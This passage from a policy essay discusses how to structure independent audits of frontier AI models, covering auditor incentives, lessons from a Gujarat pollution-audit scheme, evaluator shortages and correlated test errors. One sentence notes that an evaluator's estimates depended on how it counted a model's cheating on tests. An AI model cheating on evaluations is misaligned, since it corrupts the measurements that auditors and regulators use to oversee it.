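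The scheme's main advantage is that auditors are much easier to deter from false reporting than developers are. An auditor loses no money when a model is designated hazardous, even if the designation costs the developer $50 million. Once the developer can no longer rehire or dismiss the auditor, the auditor gains little from a false report and could lose its approval for filing one. A developer facing a $50 million loss could still afford a large bribe, but it would have to commit a crime, which it doesn't when it simply chooses a friendly auditor, a normal business practice.

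The history of financial auditing suggests that legislators will resist changing auditors' incentives. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a body to oversee auditors, and three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly. Congress didn't adopt that requirement, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed these incentives.

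*Frontier AI Auditing* is cautious about changing who pays auditors. It requires payment from a source other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above, though it calls for urgent work on other ways of paying. It also wants companies to disclose their financial ties to auditors and use standard contracts that make it harder to shop around. It proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the one in financial auditing, which could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. The Gujarat results suggest moving faster, because auditors there lied under an old system that also had accreditation and penalties on paper.

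Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of similar firms measured the same few pollutants. An AI audit needs people who understand viruses, hacking, computer security and corporate governance, and a firm with expertise in one may have none in another. A state could assign a lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists who are subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules.

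### A shortage of evaluators

There may not be enough qualified people for any form of outside checking. In their November 2026 report for Carnegie, Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

The report's list of contributors gives some idea of how small the field is. Since finishing work on it, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has moved to OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has gone to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. The report discloses these moves, and there is no reason to think they affected it. But someone who audits a company may well hope to work there later,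 at a salary no nonprofit can match.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a cooling-off period before people move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. This is sensible, but it worsens the shortage of evaluators in the short run because it rules out many of the people who know most about frontier models. A regulator could begin with a short waiting period and lengthen it as more evaluators become available.

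The Illinois timetable leaves about a year from December 2026 to find and train auditors. A new law may help by creating demand, since few people will start an audit firm when nobody has to hire one. But firms with no particular skill in AI may meet that demand by working through checklists.

### Honest auditors with the same bad tests

In Gujarat, the instruments worked and the problem was dishonest reporting. In AI testing, the tests themselves are also a problem, and an honest auditor doesn't fix them. If a hacking test contains 20 impossible questions, an auditor who reruns it will reproduce the developer's flawed score. METR is independent of OpenAI, but its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol still depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating.

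In the earlier example, the developer's test catches 75% of the 4 hazardous models and wrongly flags 25% of the 16 harmless ones. An auditor who runs the same test the same way will catch the same 3 hazardous models and miss the same one. If the auditor instead uses a different test with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, and the regulator designates any model that either test flags, the two tests together will catch an average of 3.75 hazardous models. They will also flag an average of 7 harmless models instead of 4, so the second test is worth adding if missing a hazardous model is more than four times as bad as designating a harmless one.

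In practice, auditors and developers would make related mistakes, because they read the same papers and often use the same public benchmarks. An auditor therefore adds most by doing what the developer didn't, such as writing new questions, building a better harness or raising the token budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* rightly says that auditors should be free to choose their own measures instead of only validating the company's. Rerunning the developer's tests is still a worthwhile check for lying, but it serves a different purpose and costs much less.

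This also makes the Gujarat scheme's bonus for accuracy risky to copy. Auditors earned it when their readings matched the engineers', and the bonus worked because the engineers' readings were close to the truth. If an AI auditor earned a bonus for matching a second evaluator, the easiest way to earn it would be to run the same test as everyone else. An auditor who found a dangerous ability with an unusual method would disagree with the second evaluator and lose the bonus, so regulators should pay for accuracy only where they can reliably check it.
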